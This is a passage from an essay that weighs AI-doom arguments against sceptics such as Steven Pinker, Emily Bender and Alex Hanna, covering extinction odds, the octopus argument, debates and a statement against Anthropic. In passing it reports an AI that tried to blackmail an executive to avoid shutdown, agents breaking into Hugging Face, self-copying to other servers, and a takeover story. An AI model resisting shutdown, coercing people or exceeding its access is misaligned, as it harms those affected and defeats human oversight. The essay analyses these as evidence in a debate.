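Pinker then notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three, which makes it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. Alexander has not given a date, Pinker says, but "AI 2027" gave 2027 as the most likely year, and it was about six weeks away. That date was for the arrival of extremely capable AI, though readers could easily take it as the year everyone was expected to die. The passage Pinker had just quoted puts the killing in mid-2030. He does add that its authors'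 median dates for extremely capable AI were later than 2027.

Pinker calls such probabilities "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins quotes. He is right to ask where the numbers come from, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already shown in detail how little basis they have. But a range from 20% to 33% is hardly false precision. "Preposterous" is also an estimate, of a probability close to zero, and Pinker has no better method for arriving at it, so his objection justifies caution in using Alexander's number but gives little reason to prefer his own.

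Both men like bets, and a bet could help with this part of the dispute. Because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, they could bet on something that would happen earlier if Alexander is right, such as an AI being caught copying itself to another company's computers by a certain date.

### Who runs the power stations

Pinker also argues that AI's dependence on people is insurance against an apocalypse. He reasons that people make its chips and generate its electricity, so an AI that killed everyone would soon destroy itself. According to Robbins, Alexander replies that people will hand control to the machines.

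Pinker's argument that AI depends on people is a good one against an AI that turns on humanity next year, but it does not apply to the story that opens his essay. In that story, the AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels during its last months with humans, and kills people only when it no longer needs them. To rule this out, Pinker has to show that people would refuse to automate their mines, chip factories and power stations, or would keep a way of stopping them. Alexander has to explain why governments would give up that control, and Kokotajlo's answer, fear of China, is still only a prediction. AI does depend on people for now, and how long that lasts is partly up to them.

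### Suffering machines and distant galaxies

The letters also cover whether AI can suffer. Robbins reports that Pinker calls concern for a machine's suffering "depraved". Alexander points to a "pain vector", a pattern of activity inside a model associated with pain, and compares sceptics to the surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic.

The pattern by itself proves little, because a model that has learned to predict human writing needs some way of representing pain, just as it needs one for Paris. Infants also have nerves and brains much like those of adults, so the surgeons were ignoring far better evidence than anyone has about AI. Alexander's comparison does show that being confidently wrong about another being's pain can cause harm, and the word "depraved" expresses great confidence. None of this affects the argument about doom, because whether a machine can suffer doesn't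 determine whether it is dangerous.

*Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes an earlier complaint by Pinker that parts of the effective altruism movement went wrong when they moved from preventing malaria to "seeding the galaxy with supercomputers". He described a habit of starting with a couple of assumptions and adding one dubious step after another. In his September letter he still claimed to share Alexander's commitment to rationality and effective altruism, at least in their "lower-case versions".

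This is a serious objection to justifying AI safety by counting trillions of future minds, because a number that large can outweigh almost any doubt about how likely they are to exist. But it misses Alexander's main concern, which is people alive today. If he is right about a one-in-five chance of extinction, the expected loss is about 1.6 billion of them, without counting any future minds.

The complaint about long chains of reasoning is more damaging. Alexander's short argument in October, that each GPT is cleverer than the last, supports only the conclusion that AI will become cleverer than people. Such an AI would cause extinction only if it also had bad goals, its developers failed to notice, and nobody could stop it. Alexander has a separate argument for each of these conditions, and Pinker can reasonably doubt any of them.

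### What Alexander called dishonourable

Alexander was also angry about how Pinker had treated people who fear AI. He accused Pinker of making, or helping to spread, claims that they fear it only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that others should laugh them out of the room.

Pinker said he was puzzled, because he had never criticised Alexander or publicly disagreed with him. He said he admired Alexander's brilliance and integrity, and apologised for any unintended offence. He stood by "preposterous" as a description of most doom scenarios, beginning with the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips, and said that rationalists should not confuse an attack on an idea with an attack on a person.

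The distinction is sound, but Pinker hasn't always kept to it. In the remarks quoted on Marginal Revolution, he wrote that people who discuss the AI threat share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. It is fair to criticise the habit, but membership in a community doesn't show whether someone's reasoning is good. His 2018 joke about women was also close to the first item on Alexander's list, though Pinker was making a point about evolution.

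Alexander's charge is weaker where it relies on other people's statements that Pinker shared, since people share posts for many reasons. Alexander didn't think the apology settled the matter. He replied that California law forbade him to challenge Pinker to a real duel, and that it would be "viscerally satisfying" to watch him squirm on stage instead. He was at least partly joking, but the remark is awkward in a complaint about someone else's manners. He also said he felt a little bad that podcasters and debating societies had pestered Pinker since the challenge.

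Even if Pinker behaved badly, he could still be right about AI. His failed predictions, however, bear on how far to trust his judgement about the technology, and Alexander would have made a stronger case by listing them separately from the insults.

### AI safety without AI doom

In his November subtitle, Pinker promised to explain the difference between AI safety and AI doom. A person can want companies to test their products and pay for the damage they cause without believing that AI will exterminate anyone. Robbins notes that by the end both men agreed that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate but not ban it.

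The agreement about a ban is less firm than it sounds. Robbins also reports that Alexander sees only two acceptable futures: either alignment research succeeds, or minds smarter than ours are permanently banned. Alexander apparently opposes banning today's AI but would accept a ban on something much more capable. Pinker thinks "superintelligence" is a muddled idea, so he has little reason to want a law against it.

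They also favour different rules. Pinker's safeguards include making companies liable for harm, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. Liability works well when a chatbot gives bad advice, because the victim can sue and the company can pay. It works poorly for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, and it can't work after extinction because nobody would be left to sue. Limits on computing power take effect before any harm, but they also restrict a good deal of research that would never have hurt anyone. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible should prefer Pinker's rules, so the two can't settle the policy question without returning to their disagreement about how likely extinction is.

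Pinker now emphasizes regulation more than he did in 2018, when he expected good engineering to take care of most of the danger. His views on intelligence, the desire for power and the harm done by gloomy predictions have hardly changed.

### Pinker and the statement about Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, five days before his long essay came out, Pinker appeared first on the list of signatories to a statement against Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could "concentrate power and escape human control" while racing to build it first. It says Anthropic has used its reputation for safety to court investors, staff and the public, has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and "is not a safe AI company".

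*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, which also published the 2023 statement on extinction, calls the signatories a "rare coalition". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, singled out Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos and wants AI development to go faster. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also signed, as did Gary Marcus and several leaders of the campaign to pause AI. Since both Verdon and Soares signed, almost nothing can be inferred about Pinker's P(doom) from his signature.

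The wording explains how both men could sign. The signatories attribute the warning about losing control to Anthropic and don't say whether they believe it themselves. A person could therefore sign because they think Anthropic is making a real danger worse or because they think it is using an imaginary one to sell shares. The signatories call the company's "attempt to amass power" "reckless", which is a complaint about politics as much as about technology. Pinker published an essay against AI doom the following week, so it is very unlikely that he had changed his mind about extinction.

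By signing, Pinker has said publicly that one of the leading AI companies is unsafe and has weakened its own safeguards. In 2018 he dismissed the idea of a runaway machine partly because he trusted engineers to test what they built before giving it any power. He can still argue that a careless company will cause ordinary accidents, and that courts and regulators will step in long before anything worse happens. But he can no longer rely so heavily on the good sense of the people building AI, which was his shortest answer to the story of the flooded town.

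## Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who reject the terms of the debate

Marcus and Pinker think AI is very unlikely to wipe out humanity. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), object to the question itself, because they deny that "AI" is one thing that could become cleverer or more dangerous than people. They have hardly ever debated anyone who warns of catastrophe, and they say they don't want to.

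### Whether "AI" names one thing

In her 2026 encyclopedia article, Bender traces the term "artificial intelligence" to a grant proposal that the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote for a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. She says it was a marketing term from the start, because McCarthy's group needed a label that would tie together several different problems, appeal to a funder and set their work apart from the rival field of cybernetics.

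People now use the label "AI" for software that predicts the shapes of proteins, plays Go, transcribes speech, matches photographs of faces or produces text. Bender argues that when companies present all of these as one technology, they create the illusion of a machine that can learn anything, when each system was built for its own purpose. She also considers human intelligence an ill-defined concept with roots in race science. If she is right on both points, it is unclear what it would mean for AI to surpass human intelligence.

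In an August 2026 essay, Bender and the writer Decca Muldowney give the example of someone who defended "genAI" to Bender using a definition so broad that it included optical character recognition, which turns scanned pages into text. They agree that this technology is useful, and say that data reporters relied on it for years before the current boom. But a person who likes it doesn't have to defend chatbots as well.

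This is good advice for anyone weighing evidence about AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction in *AI Snake Oil* between software that predicts people's lives and software that generates text. It is less effective as an objection to the forecasts of doom. "AI 2027" is about one kind of system, agents built on large language models, and its story would be the same if it used that phrase throughout. Bender's claim that every system is purpose-built is true of the protein software, but people use the same Claude model to translate letters, write programs and prove theorems.

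The most detailed hostile review of the book, *"The AI Con" Con*, comes from a blogger who defends longtermism, the view that the interests of future people should weigh heavily in what we do now. The reviewer objects that things can exist without an agreed definition. Philosophers have never agreed on what knowledge is, but people know things, and no court would acquit a murderer because scholars disagree about the word "murder". This answers Bender and Hanna's complaint that "general intelligence" has no accepted definition, but not Bender's better point that a vague category lets people use the success of one technology to sell another.

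### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender's view of chatbots goes back to an argument she made with the computational linguist Alexander Koller. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between the form and what a speaker intends to communicate. They illustrate the difference with a story:

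1. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages along an underwater cable.
2. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is so good at spotting patterns that it learns to predict how one person will answer the other.
3. The octopus cuts the cable and takes one person's place. Small talk goes well. When the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can get away with a compliment.
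4. Then a bear attacks the islander, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything in the world, so it can't help.

Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. The claim was controversial before they published the paper. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a long response to it, traces the dispute to a Twitter argument in 2018 and describes the discussion since then as a mixture of interest, debate and "outright confusion".

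A common reply is that text contains a lot of information about the world. The octopus overheard two people chatting, while a language model has read many descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons. Someone who has never seen a bear can learn from a book how to behave near one. Bender can answer that such a reader has seen other animals and so already understands many of the words.

A simpler problem for the argument is that current chatbots give sensible answers to questions like the one about the bear, whereas GPT-2 gave useless ones when Bender and Koller tested it. That doesn't refute their claim about meaning, since a system might give good advice without understanding it. But the octopus story is persuasive because the octopus can't help the islander. If it could save the islander's life, many readers would care much less about whether it understood the word "bear".

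The argument also applies only to systems trained purely to predict strings of text, which is how *Climbing towards NLU* defines a language model. Developers now also train models on images, and reward them when they write a program that runs or complete a task. The hostile reviewer complains that *The AI Con* ignores this later training. Whether these rewards teach a model what anyone means by a word is debatable, but they do teach it something other than which words tend to follow which, so an argument about pure text prediction can't settle what these models can learn.

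The same reviewer argues that human brains also learn by association. This is less convincing, because people associate words with things they see and touch, which the octopus can't do.

### The debate with Sébastien Bubeck

Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck at the Computer History Museum in California on 25 March 2025. According to the museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), they debated whether language models really understand or only mimic their training data. Bubeck was a researcher at OpenAI, not a safety advocate. At Microsoft, he had been the lead author of a 2023 paper that claimed to see "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in GPT-4. Bender and her co-authors had coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a model that mimics text without understanding it.

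Bender said that people understand language by using context and cues from the speaker as well as the words, and that a chatbot's output seems to make sense only because its users interpret it. She said the claim that chatbots understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, which outsiders can't assess while companies hide their training data. In her view, a good answer mostly shows how closely a system has modelled that data.

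Bubeck replied that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder". He didn't think benchmarks could show it either, and said people could judge it only by probing a system to see how deep it could go. He suggested asking whether the chatbot had helped its user understand something.

Bender and Bubeck agreed more than the debate format implied. Bubeck also disliked the term "AI", because he thinks language models are intelligent but not in the way people are, and he agreed that it is unwise to treat chatbots as if they had human minds. He partly agreed with Bender that no benchmark can stand in for the "whole wide world" outside it.

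Bender and Bubeck disagreed much more about whether people should use the technology. Bender urged people to refuse synthetic text in schools, hospitals and courts, where she thinks it is worse than nothing. Bubeck wanted people to try the tools and decide for themselves.

The museum's account doesn't mention extinction, and neither position implies anything about it. AI could be harmless even if Bubeck is right about understanding, and if Bender is right, a system that understands nothing could still shut down a power grid.

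### "Behaves as if it understands"

Kokotajlo and his co-authors tried to avoid the question of whether AI understands anything. In a footnote to "AI 2027", they invite doubtful readers to replace "understands" with "behaves as if it understands", since they think the change makes no difference to the story.

In *AGI*, an episode of their podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, Bender and Hanna (2025) called this an attempt to get around the fact that language models are "synthetic text extruding machines". Bender said it matters a great deal whether people believe the output or recognise it as synthetic text. That is true when the danger comes from someone trusting a chatbot, such as a patient who takes bad medical advice. Recognising the output as synthetic doesn't help when a program acts on another computer, because a server accepts a stolen password whether or not the program understands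 what a password is.

Safety researchers usually make this point by talking about goals or actions. The hostile reviewer says the book misleadingly describes the feared machines as "sentient" enough to have their own preferences, although people who warn of doom have repeatedly said that AI could be dangerous without being conscious. A system that reliably steers towards a result can do harm on the way, whether or not it is conscious.

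Bender and Hanna answered a version of this argument in May 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI. The AI researcher David Krueger, a panellist, said that people who worry about losing control are thinking of autonomous agents rather than chatbots. Bender and Hanna (2026) played a clip of this in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*. Bender described an agent as a text machine that someone has connected to other software "so that you can have random actions taken in the world". Hanna said that what matters is which systems people connect it to and how much control they give up, and accused Krueger of drawing attention away from the people who make those decisions.

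Hanna's answer is close to Narayanan's distinction between capability and power. It is a sensible account of who is to blame, and critics of OpenAI said much the same after its agents broke into Hugging Face two months later. But Bender's word "random" doesn't describe that incident well, because the agents worked together to get into systems that nobody had connected them to. Even someone who holds OpenAI fully responsible still has to explain why the agents were so effective.

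Another speaker, the physicist Max Tegmark, described a test in which an AI learned that an executive was about to shut it down, found evidence in his email that he was having an affair, and tried to blackmail him. Bender replied that Anthropic had been writing "interactive fiction" with its model Claude, which produced a sequence of words corresponding to that story. She was right that the company and the affair were invented, which Tegmark did not mention. But if someone connects a model to a real mailbox, the words it produces can be sent as real emails. The test is therefore weak evidence about how often an AI would attempt blackmail, but better evidence that it is capable of doing so.

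They also rejected Krueger's claim that AI companies use AI to write almost all their code and are trying to automate research. Hanna asked for evidence and objected that scores on tests such as SWE-bench don't show that a system can do real work. She had a good case about SWE-bench, because OpenAI had said in February that its Verified version had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training, as Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). METR's later estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is closer to the evidence Hanna wanted.

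When Krueger said he would be surprised if superintelligence took 20 years, Bender joked that she would be too, because "I think it's never gonna happen". This is a very confident forecast. If "superintelligence" had no meaning, nobody could say whether it would happen, so she seems to understand roughly what Krueger is predicting and to disagree with him.

### Two kinds of hype

Bender's quarrel with people who warn of doom became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in support. On 31 March Timnit Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, published a statement rejecting the letter.

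Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the statement. The four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to distinguish real media from synthetic, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations by directing attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds". They wrote that the real harms come from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", a line quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

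Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what the letter meant by systems "more powerful than GPT4", and that ignoring present harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* also reports that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. The four had reason to be annoyed, since the letter used their work to support a fear they didn't share. But the two documents agreed on some policies, and neither side did much to develop that agreement.

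*The AI Con* generalises the complaint. According to a review in Scroll.in, the book argues that "boosters", who promise abundance, and "doomers", who predict extinction, both tell the public that AI is about to become immensely powerful. This message makes the companies' products sound more important than they are and distracts from lost work, racial and gender stereotypes and damage to the environment. In a passage quoted in Eye magazine, Bender and Hanna say that people who care about humanity's future ought to be working to cut carbon emissions. Instead, they see a "mad dash towards ever-larger models" that use more and more energy.

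That passage describes the AI companies better than it describes the people who want to stop them. Many who warn of doom have spent years demanding that companies stop building larger models, and several leaders of the pause campaign signed the statement against Anthropic in November 2026. Bender and Hanna also write that the idea of alignment assumes something they reject, "that AI development is inevitable". The hostile reviewer replies that a government can prepare for biological weapons without thinking them inevitable. Campaigners for a pause can hardly believe that AI is inevitable either, since they are asking governments to prevent it. In her closing remarks against Bubeck, Bender told the audience that nothing is inevitable.

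Bender and Hanna have heard the objection that doomers oppose the AI companies too, but they don't think this makes doomers allies. Their guest in May 2026, the technology policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, called that reasoning the "enemy of my enemy is my friend" fallacy, and warned that effective altruists were spending heavily on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. Bender said that neither side represents most people. Hanna pointed to Tegmark's statement that he wanted the benefits of AI without superintelligence, which she took to mean that he wouldn't mind a few companies gaining enormous power as long as they built something else.

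Hanna's distinction is real, because a treaty against superintelligence could leave today's companies just as rich and their workers no better off. Bender's objection to such a treaty is weaker. She said the comparison with nuclear arms control fails because those treaties cover what governments do, while an AI treaty would have to cover private companies. But governments have signed treaties that cover private companies, such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

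Someone could investigate whether talk of doom distracts from other harms, but Bender and Hanna mostly rely on examples. Their main example in the episode is Sanders, who fits only partly. They complain that he mentioned data centres and jobs at the panel and then spent most of the time on extinction. But Maréchal, who had been to a press conference he gave with union leaders a few weeks earlier, said that apart from a few remarks about doom he had been "really on point" about AI and labour. At least in his case, fear of extinction hasn't replaced concern about labour.

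### Why the two sides rarely meet

Neither Bender nor Hanna seems to have publicly debated a leading AI safety researcher. *Media*, the list of interviews on Bender's university website, includes dozens of podcasts, many of them about the book. The nearest thing to a direct exchange is a 70-minute conversation with the journalist Robert Wright in January 2026, published as *The Case Against AI*. Wright isn't a safety researcher, but he told Lawfare that almost nobody takes AI seriously enough and that today's models do understand.

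Wright, Bender and Hanna discussed whether AI is useful, how it affects jobs and whether models understand anything. According to the hostile reviewer, Wright asked how they could know that AI isn't conscious when nobody can be certain that even other people are. Bender answered that she doesn't talk to people who won't accept her humanity as an axiom. The reviewer found this bizarre. Her answer doesn't address Wright's question, but it explains much about her refusals, because she thinks comparing people to language models demeans people and so takes the usual opening move in this argument as an insult.

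Hanna gave a different reason when she and Bender discussed "AI 2027", which had invited critics to state their disagreements publicly. She asked why she should debate people whose every assumption she considers absurd. Bender added, "We're gonna ridicule them, is what we're gonna do." They regard ridicule as a method. 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna* takes its title from this idea, and their own podcast copies an old television comedy in which the characters mock bad films.

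They also link the fear of AI to TESCREAL, an acronym that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined for seven movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Bender and Hanna trace these movements to eugenics. The reviewer replies that a movement's origins don't show whether its claims are true. The reviewer adds that effective altruists fund charities that save about 50,000 lives a year, mostly in poor countries, though this doesn't show whether AI is dangerous either.

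Bender and Hanna's mockery can lead to mistakes and make their good criticism easy to miss. While reading "AI 2027" aloud, Hanna noticed a credit to FutureSearch and decided that a model had written part of the forecast, but FutureSearch is a forecasting company. Her best criticism was about protest, which she studies. The scenario has 10,000 people marching against AI in Washington in 2026, as if that were a lot. Hanna said that around 300,000 marched there at the height of the opposition to the Iraq war, and that people usually protest about jobs and the economy rather than a technology. A listener had noticed that the word "union" never appears in the text. The forecast depends on the public failing to stop a race between companies, so it matters if "AI 2027" misunderstands how people organise. Hanna knows more about this question than Kokotajlo or Narayanan, who argued about it at length.

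Bender has been unhappy with the results when others put her views next to doomers'. She regrets speaking to Vox for a 2025 series, which she says presented the octopus as a thought experiment about an AI, like the one about paperclips. She also gave an interview for *The AI Doc*, a 2026 film in which an expectant father asks experts whether AI will destroy the world. Muldowney and Bender (2026) say in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* that she agreed because she thought he wanted to make sense of the subject for his audience. They call the film hype "of the doomer-booster variety" and complain that he let his speakers make false claims unchallenged.

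Safety researchers have given fewer reasons for ignoring Bender and Hanna. The hostile reviewer, who did read the whole book, says Bender and Hanna rarely respond to objections and admit they don't use the technology. Bender would probably see nothing wrong with not using it, since a person can study the tobacco industry without smoking, but it's harder to notice changes in a product you don't use.

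### What the proofs of 2026 mean for the octopus

Bender and Muldowney's uncompromising August 2026 essay describes six habits of people who want to admit the harms of "AI" and still leave room for responsible use. One is *exceptionalism*, in which people say that chatbots are dangerous for others but that they themselves know how to check the output. Bender and Muldowney ask how such people could know they are safe.

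Another is *wishcasting*, in which people point to a scientific discovery outside their own field and ask how anyone could oppose AI. Bender and Muldowney answer that people who argue this way lump different technologies together and usually rely on excited news reports that obscure which technology did what.

The essay came out three months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and its answer doesn't fit that result well. Claude, which produced the proof, is the kind of system Bender calls a text extruding machine. A computer checked the proof, so nobody has to trust the news reports. The proof is also hard to reconcile with her claim that good answers mostly show how closely a model has copied its training data. Nobody had a proof of the hypothesis before, so one could not have leaked into that data, though she and Hanna could fairly suspect such a leak with the answers to a coding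 test.

Bender could still keep the octopus argument. A formal proof is valid because of its form alone, so a program can check one without knowing what a prime number is. Mathematics may therefore be the subject in which a system that knows only form can go furthest, and the proof doesn't show that Claude understands a frightened person asking about a bear. But if Bender defends the argument this way, she has to accept that something without understanding can do what the best mathematicians could not. She could then no longer use these systems' lack of understanding, which was her main reason for not fearing them, to predict what they will fail to do.

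Bender's objections to how companies make and sell the technology don't depend on any of this. A proof doesn't show that a hospital should use a chatbot, or that the companies had a right to the writing they trained it on. Bender and Muldowney ask people to decide what they value before deciding whether to use these tools. Someone could refuse the tools on those grounds while believing they work extremely well.
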